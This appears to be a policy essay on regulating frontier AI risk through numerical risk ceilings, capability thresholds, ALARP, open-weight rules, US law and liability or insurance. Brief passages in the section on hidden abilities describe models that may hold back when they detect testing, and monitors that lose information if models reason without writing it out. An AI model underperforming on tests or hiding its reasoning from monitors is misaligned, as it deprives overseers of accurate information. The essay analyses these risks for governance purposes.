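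OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly report whether a model has reached a capability threshold. OpenAI treated GPT-5.5 as having "high" biological capability but described the help it gives as "modest". Google DeepMind judged in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its threshold for weapons of mass destruction. These findings are easier to check than a claim that risk is "very low", but they don't measure how much risk remains once the safeguards are in place.

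### Low estimates and hidden abilities

Because risk estimates depend on so many uncertain inputs, a company can easily understate its risk to meet a limit. Koessler and colleagues warn that the resulting number may look more objective than it is. Capability thresholds are also open to interpretation. Anthropic's April 2026 policy has a threshold for models that significantly help experts create new biological or chemical weapons. The company acknowledged that many models already meet this threshold if it is read literally, but said that this reading did not match the risk it had in mind and that it would probably revise the wording. The company may well be right, but it was interpreting a threshold it had written itself.

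Honest testers can also underestimate a model. A model that completes the simulated network takeover 5 percent of the time has a 60 percent chance of failing all ten runs, while criminals can try thousands of times. The success rate also rises with the computing budget, and the researchers who ran the test found no plateau. A model that detects that it is being tested may hold back, which is another possible explanation for Opus 4.6's weaker result in biology.

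Monitoring may not make up for these gaps. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how AI systems might become harder to audit, monitor and investigate. For instance, if models became able to solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, a monitor that reads the reasoning would have less information. If a developer assumes its monitors catch 99 percent of dangerous actions but they catch only 95 percent, it will underestimate the remaining risk by a factor of five.

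Outside assessors are the most natural remedy for biased estimates. METR, for example, reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 case that the risk from automated research was very low. With access to some unpublished material, METR concluded that the report did not adequately support that claim and found significant problems with the argument's rigour (*Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). The workshop's participants wanted assessors who do not also sell services to the companies they audit. But an assessor can still miss risks that the tests fail to detect, and a critical review protects the public only if someone is required to act on it.

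Koessler and colleagues also suggest asking different experts about different steps, so that no one person can steer the final estimate. For a biological attack, one group might estimate the planning stage and another the release. This makes manipulation harder but can hide a cause that affects several steps at once. Suppose an attack has five steps, and experts cannot tell whether a new model gives a 90 percent or a 10 percent chance of success at each. Five groups working separately would each answer 50 percent, and multiplying their answers gives 3 percent. But if the chance is either 90 percent at every step or 10 percent at every step, the attack's overall chance of success averages about 30 percent. Someone therefore has to check the whole chain for common causes after the groups have finished.

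A safety margin allows for errors nobody has found, including flaws in the safety argument. Anterola and colleagues build one into their sketch of a biological threshold, which would apply even if only the worst tenth of simulated outcomes exceeded the limit. The margin has to reflect how wrong the estimate could be. In the cyber example, the estimated harm from release to vetted customers is about a third of the $1 billion reference, but it would be $1.9 billion if total cybercrime were at the top of its range and vetting worked only a third as well as assumed.

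### Whether cost-benefit analysis needs the same estimates

Regulators can apply a limit without estimating costs and lost benefits, as balancing requires. But they must estimate the total level of risk to know whether it exceeds the limit, whereas for balancing they can use an estimate of how much a precaution changes the risk.

Poor estimates do most damage to a rule when its dividing line falls inside the range of uncertainty. Using the cyber figures, suppose a developer is deciding whether to move a model from filtered public release to vetted customers only. The move would prevent about $39 billion of harm a year, or anything from $8 billion to $78 billion depending on the true cost of cybercrime. If the public would lose benefits worth $30 billion, balancing gives no clear answer, but a $1 billion limit rules out public release across the whole range. Now suppose the developer is considering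 whether to withdraw the model from vetted customers too, at a cost of $2 billion a year in lost benefits. Balancing favours keeping their access throughout the range, since withdrawal would prevent at most $630 million of harm. Whether the limit allows that access depends on whether the vetting works as well as assumed.

For unprecedented catastrophes, a regulator can fall back on break-even analysis, which needs only a plausible reduction in risk. Experiments can help in judging that reduction, but less than they seem to, because the risk a model adds depends on the starting risk. Suppose a trial shows that a model doubles a novice's chance of making a biological weapon. The model adds 1 in 100,000 per attempt if the chance was originally 1 in 100,000, but 1 in 100 if it was originally 1 in 100. Applying either cost-benefit balancing or a no-harm threshold therefore requires an estimate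 of the starting chance and of the number of people who would try.

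## How could a limit that excludes costs work for frontier AI?

No developer can yet prove that its model has less than a 1 in 50,000 chance per year of causing a disaster. A law that required such proof would either ban every powerful model or reward the company with the most optimistic risk estimate. A better design would follow the American nuclear regulator, which uses numerical safety goals to guide the rules that operators must follow. An AI regulator would have to set safeguards that meet the risk limit, and companies would have to adopt them.

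### A two-tier design

The legislature would first choose a ceiling on the yearly chance that frontier AI contributes to an event that kills 50 or more people. California's SB 53 uses a similar casualty threshold to define catastrophic risk. Legislators could weigh AI's benefits when choosing the ceiling, but no company could later cite costs to have it changed. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that engineers and self-certifying companies should not make this choice. It calls for public deliberation on acceptable failure rates, which standards bodies would then turn into technical requirements.

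A regulator would work out which combinations of abilities and safeguards keep the risk below the ceiling. It might decide, for instance, that a model able to take over a corporate network unaided may go only to vetted customers. The calculation would need a safety margin. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) explain in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that the margin in Europe's Code of Practice must allow for abilities a model gains after testing, tests that underestimate its abilities, and users who get around its safeguards.

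The developer would bear the burden of proof. To offer a dangerous model to vetted customers, it would need most of the evidence that Anterola and colleagues list: how often its identity checks admit the wrong people, how often users evade its monitoring, how well it protects accounts and the model from theft, and whether outsiders can get access through a customer. Accredited assessors would check this evidence. The rules should also cover use inside the company, because developers often deploy their most advanced systems internally first. Ziosi and colleagues report that outsiders know little about how developers make these deployment decisions.

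The response to a breach would depend on its type. If a new estimate put the risk above the ceiling, the developer would have to tell the regulator and test further, since the estimate might be wrong. If a model lacked a required safeguard, the developer would have to restrict or withdraw the model until it added the safeguard, whatever the cost. A fine alone would not be enough, because a rich company could pay it and keep taking the risk.

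Below the ceiling, developers would have to reduce risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). A floor below which risk counts as negligible is harder to justify, because even a tiny probability of a global catastrophe can mean thousands of expected deaths. The regulator could instead exempt models below a stated level of ability. This would spare small developers most of the paperwork, and the regulator would not have to declare any chance of global catastrophe acceptable.

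### Ten developers under one ceiling

Suppose the legislature borrows the British limit for a major industrial site, a 1 in 5,000 yearly chance of an accident that kills 50 or more people. If it applies this limit separately to ten developers, and each runs exactly at the limit with independent risks, the combined chance is

1 − (1 − 1/5,000)¹⁰ ≈ 1 in 500 a year,

or about 2 percent over a decade.

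To hold the whole industry to 1 in 5,000, the regulator would have to divide the limit, for example into ten shares of 1 in 50,000. If each developer stays within its share and counts every disaster to which its model contributes, the industry's total risk cannot exceed 1 in 5,000, even if attackers use several models at once. This avoids the main problem with marginal risk, because no developer could leave out an attack on the ground that a rival's model would have made it possible anyway.

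A developer could then divide its share among different dangers. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) describes risk tolerance as a "budget", and would let a company that wants better coding abilities allocate more of it to the risk of cyberattacks. The paper's fictional example, which keeps the yearly chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1 percent, is much looser than the British limit. At $10 million per life, that damage is equivalent to 50 deaths, and 1 percent is 50 times the chance the British limit allows.

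If an eleventh developer entered the market, each equal share would fall to 1 in 55,000 unless the regulator had kept some of the total in reserve. The regulator would also have to treat companies under common ownership as one, or a developer could split itself up to gain more shares. The regulator could instead auction the shares. Costs would then influence who may create the risk but not the total, much as American states can consider costs when they decide which polluters must cut emissions. But no test can distinguish a risk of 1 in 50,000 from one of 1 in 55,000, so the shares could only be a rough guide to how strict the safeguards should be.

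The cyber estimates discussed earlier show how the ceiling might work. They imply that publicly releasing a model like Claude Mythos Preview would add about a 1 in 380 yearly chance of an attack causing more than $1 billion in damage. If the law treated that damage like 100 deaths, extending the British limit in proportion would allow a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, and public release would carry about 26 times that risk. Vetting customers cuts the total estimated harm by more than 99 percent. If it cut the chance of these large attacks equally, the risk would fall to about 1 in 80,000. That is within the limit for the whole industry but slightly above a one-tenth share of it, 1 in 100,000, so the developer would need somewhat better vetting.

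The British figure may still be the wrong one to divide. Ministers accepted it for industrial sites in one place, but an AI model can affect people everywhere, and its developer may replace it within months. AI may also bring far larger benefits than a chemical works. The figure also covers only one size of accident, and the table extends it to other sizes in proportion to the number of deaths.

| Deaths, at least | Limit for the whole industry, per year | Share for each of ten developers, per year |
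|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1 billion |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800 billion | 1 in 8 trillion |

No developer could show that it met the limits in the last two rows. For dangers on that scale, the law could add "red lines", which forbid certain abilities whatever the safeguards. In March 2024, for example, Western and Chinese scientists proposed banning any AI that could copy or improve itself without people's explicit approval and help. Aviation rules similarly forbid designs in which a single failure could be catastrophic. A red line would need a precise definition, though, because developers already use AI to help build its successors.

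### What experts and the public would accept

Experts broadly support a two-tier design but disagree about how strictly to apply it. Schuett, Choi and colleagues invited 379 experts from government, business, universities and civil society to take part in their *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), and 166 did so in September and October 2024. The participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

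| Proposal | Average rating |
|---|---|
| A level above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| A level below which risk is broadly acceptable | 0.91 |
| Between the two, further precautions unless their cost is grossly disproportionate | 0.90 |
| Further scrutiny when a model exceeds a risk threshold | 1.49 |
| A strict rule for models that exceed a risk threshold, such as a ban on deployment | 0.00 |
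| A pause when a model crosses a red line | 1.27 |
| Accredited third parties check whether models exceed thresholds | 1.28 |
| Panels of stakeholders set the thresholds | 1.08 |
| Governments alone set them | −0.42 |
| AI companies alone set them | −1.43 |

The experts were neutral on a strict rule mainly because they distrusted current risk estimates. They were far more willing to stop development because a model had a forbidden ability than because of an estimated probability of harm, which supports making companies meet specific requirements. They also disliked leaving the choice to governments alone, which is a reason for a legislature to ask a broad panel to propose the numerical limit.

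Participants gave similar, lukewarm support to basing risk thresholds on expert opinion (0.63), limits from other industries (0.61) and cost-benefit analysis (0.59). They were neutral about basing them on the risks people accept in everyday life. Participants from private companies slightly disagreed with deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds, while the others supported it. Their disagreement matters because the regulator's main task in this design would be to convert risk thresholds into capability thresholds.

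Only about 115 to 120 people answered the survey's questions on the number of thresholds. Schuett and colleagues also warn that asking so much about thresholds may have implied that they were desirable. The answers predate two years of rapid progress in AI.

The public may want a stricter limit than the experts do. *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) describes a survey of 933 Australians. Ninety-four percent expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation, where the chance of death is about 1 in 30 million per flight. Eighty percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent. Half would not accept even a 1 percent risk in return for solving climate change and living 20 years longer.

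For someone with 40 years left, a 1 percent chance of death reduces life expectancy by 0.4 years, so the half who refused turned down a gain 50 times as large. Economic models in which a 5 or 10 percent risk is worth accepting therefore assume preferences that many people say they do not have. This strengthens the argument from consent for a ceiling, but it does not show which ceiling people would choose, since they answered with nothing at stake and a limit per flight has no obvious equivalent for AI.

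Many people also give the issue little priority. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) reports that 27 percent of 3,008 American voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their top two issues. Voters might support a strict ceiling in a poll without rewarding the politicians who enact one.

### ALARP below the ceiling

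*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) proposes using ALARP in safety cases for frontier AI. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The authors start from the problem that if a model has even a negligible chance of ending humanity, the severity seems infinite, and so does the risk when calculated as probability times severity. Under ALARP, the person responsible for the risk could still deploy the model if further precautions would cost grossly more than they were worth.

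ALARP does not remove the difficulty entirely. If extinction is infinitely bad, no cost is disproportionate to any reduction in its probability, so the regulator would have to put a finite value on the harm. If it counted only people now alive and valued each life at $10 million, cutting the yearly chance of extinction by one in a billion would be worth $80 million. If costs become grossly disproportionate at ten times the benefit, a developer might have to spend $800 million a year on that reduction. For a 50-death disaster, by contrast, a developer at its 1 in 50,000 share causes 0.001 expected deaths a year. These are valued at $10,000, so it would never have to spend more than $100,000 a year to remove the remaining risk. ALARP would therefore require the most spending on the risks with the least reliable estimates.

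British regulators usually avoid such calculations by starting from recognised good practice, but Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that AI has few established standards from which to derive safety requirements. Ziosi and colleagues say that cost-benefit analysis suits safety decisions poorly when uncertainty is high and some harms are hard to quantify. They mention an alternative from climate planning, which tests each option against many plausible futures. A regulator could use this method to find safeguards that help in most scenarios and require those first.

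Feakins and colleagues' stronger argument is about timing. Existing safety cases for AI focus on whether a finished model is safe to release. But an aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests are only one part of the evidence. Feakins and colleagues want developers to record the hazards they find, what they did about each one, and who accepted the remaining risk, from the start of development until they retire the system. For example, a developer might remove dangerous biology from the training data, which is often cheaper and more reliable than trying to block every harmful answer later. If the law applied ALARP only just before release, the developer could call that option too expensive because it would have to retrain the model.

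The developer should not make the final decision about which precautions are disproportionate, because it pays for them while other people bear most of the danger. The regulator would need the power to reject the developer's reasoning.

### Lost benefits and foreign rivals

According to the summary in AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026), opponents of early rules argue that regulation would forfeit large benefits and give up strategic ground to China. Supporters reply that the abilities that speed up drug discovery also make biological attacks easier, and that nobody has worked out how to keep advanced AI under human control.

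A rigid ceiling could lead to far more deaths than it prevented. Suppose a medical model would save 5,000 lives a month but had a 1 in 2,500 yearly chance of contributing to a disaster that killed 50 people. That risk is twice the limit for the whole industry, but it amounts to 0.02 expected deaths a year, against 60,000 lives saved. The law would need an exception for health benefits with its own upper limit, like the one Congress wrote for pesticide residues. The regulator might allow up to ten times the normal risk if a model would clearly save many more lives than it endangered. The regulator could often avoid using the exception by limiting the model to hospitals and researchers, who would provide much of the medical benefit.

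Lost profits and lost economic growth would not justify an exemption. Legislators would have accepted those losses when they set the limit, and they could review it every few years in case the losses proved larger than expected. A developer that objected to the expense of a safeguard would have to persuade the legislature to change the law for everyone.

Careless foreign competitors are a weak reason to abandon a national ceiling, at least for accidents, because unsafe domestic developers would add to the danger. Suppose five foreign developers each run a 1 percent yearly risk of losing control of a dangerous system, while five domestic developers each keep their risk to 1 in 50,000. The combined risk is about 4.9 percent. If the domestic developers abandon their safeguards to keep up, it rises to about 9.6 percent.

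The objection is stronger for military competition and for misuse, where an attacker can switch to the foreign model. A country can apply its ceiling to every model that companies offer within its borders, but it cannot control what foreign developers do at home. If a rival's lead became a serious threat, the government could suspend part of the ceiling for a fixed period and explain why. That would be safer than current company policies, which let each developer judge for itself whether competition excuses it. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem", which is a good argument for a shared limit and, eventually, an international one.

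### Models that nobody can recall

A company that runs a model on its own computers can add safeguards or withdraw the model if the danger grows. If the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, anyone can keep a copy, retrain it, strip out its safeguards and build it into software that acts on its own. Anterola and colleagues assume that these changes double the expected harm from public access.

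A yearly limit is too lenient for open-weight models, because publishing the weights exposes the public to the risk in every later year as well. If a model adds a risk of 1 in 50,000 a year and people use it for ten years, the total risk is about 1 in 5,000. The total will be higher if better tools make the model more dangerous, and nobody will be able to withdraw the model. The regulator should therefore apply the limit to the model's whole expected period of use and require the developer to test versions with the safeguards removed. It could also require a trial period of controlled access before the developer publishes the weights.

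Such rules would delay independent research and make it harder for users to avoid depending on a few large companies. In Schuett and colleagues' survey, participants from private companies tended to oppose separate thresholds for open models, while other participants tended to favour them. A national rule would do little about weights published abroad, because it could stop domestic companies from hosting them but could not remove copies that people already had. The ceiling's protection is weakest here, and only an agreement among the countries with leading developers would improve it much.

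### Getting a ceiling through American law

In the United States, a binding ceiling would need a clear act of Congress. Courts often accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, a practice known as Chevron deference, until the Supreme Court ended it in *Loper Bright* in 2024. Judges now decide for themselves what such a statute means, so an agency that based a ceiling for AI on an older statute would probably lose in court.

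The statute's wording would also matter. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that EPA had to consider costs because the law directed it to regulate power plants only where this was "appropriate". A bare ban on "unreasonable" risk, like those in the abandoned state bills, would be open to the same argument. Congress should therefore write the harm, the period and the numerical limit into the statute, exclude costs from that limit as it did for toxic chemicals in 2016, and expressly authorise the regulator to choose the safeguards.

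The regulator's detailed rules would still face a cost-benefit review by the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, which checks the analysis behind major rules. Agencies withdraw about 6 percent of rules during these reviews. The office could not lawfully loosen a limit that Congress had set, but it could delay the rules or press for weaker ones wherever the evidence left room for choice. It reviews rules more strictly under some administrations than others.

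Companies or states would then probably sue, as they do over most major rules. About 30 percent of challenged rules fail in court. Judges ask whether the agency's choices were "arbitrary and capricious", which mostly means that the agency must give a sensible reason for each choice but need not put a price on everything. Courts have accepted an agency's explanation that the benefits of preventing a financial crisis were too hard to quantify, and an AI regulator could make the same argument about preventing a pandemic. The agency would have the most trouble defending how it translated a 1 in 50,000 risk into a particular test score, because it would be relying on a risk model that nobody had checked against real disasters.

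### Making developers pay for the harm

Liability law could make developers weigh the costs themselves. Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm its model causes even if it was careful, so it has a reason to buy any precaution that costs less than the damages it is expected to prevent. The government does not have to estimate either figure. But this is still cost-benefit balancing, done by the developer instead of the regulator. The owner of the imaginary plant would still refuse the $1 million safety system, because it would save only $90,000 a year in expected damages.

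Ordinary negligence law already involves a similar comparison. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites a 1932 case about a tugboat that lacked a working radio receiver. Most tugs had none, but the court still found a breach of the duty of care because a radio was cheap compared with the lost cargo. An AI developer might similarly be negligent if it ignored a cheap safeguard, even if its rivals did too. But the victims would have to prove negligence, and the company would hold most of the evidence.

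The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), a model bill from an advocacy group, would remove that burden. It would make frontier developers strictly liable when an event, or a year's harm, involves at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. If several developers helped build the model, a victim could recover the full amount from any of them. Developers that publish a model's weights would stay liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, even if someone else had modified the model. That would discourage reckless releases, but the rule would not cover a disaster in the sixth year.

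Liability works poorly when the harm exceeds what a company can pay. Suppose a disaster would kill a million people, a loss valued at $10 trillion, and the developer has $1 trillion in assets. A $5 billion safeguard that cuts the chance of disaster by 1 in 1,000 is worth $10 billion to the public. But it saves the developer only $1 billion in expected payments, so the developer will not buy it.

Compulsory insurance can help if the insurer makes its customers safer. An insurer can inspect a developer, charge more for dangerous practices or refuse to cover them. But an insured company also has less to lose, and insurers have sometimes underpriced cover to win business or settled for superficial checks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) concludes that insurance could improve safety in frontier AI if governments required cover specifically for catastrophes. Trout, who works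 for a company that insures AI, would prefer a single mutual, an insurer owned by the developers it covers. Each member would have a reason to watch the others because it would share the cost of their disasters.

American nuclear law offers a precedent. It caps an operator's liability at the most insurance the industry can obtain, which helps victims get paid quickly. Kierans and colleagues point out that the cap does not limit the damage an accident can do. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout 2024) recommends a similar system for AI that would also cover events that "easily could have caused" a catastrophe. Charging developers for near misses would give them feedback before the first disaster, but Trout does not consider the system a substitute for regulation.

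*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) suggests ways to raise more money for claims. Insurers could sell catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. If a disaster bankrupted the developer responsible, the rest of the industry could pay the remaining claims. These measures would compensate more victims and bring developers' incentives closer to the public interest, but a large enough disaster would still exhaust the funds. If an insurer can pay at most $100 billion, a fair premium for a 1 percent yearly chance of the $10 trillion disaster is $1 billion a year, although the expected harm is $100 billion a year.

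Liability cannot replace the ceiling for disasters that nobody could pay for. Extinction, for example, would leave no victims to compensate and no court to order payment. Liability could still help below the ceiling, where a developer can pay for the harm it causes.
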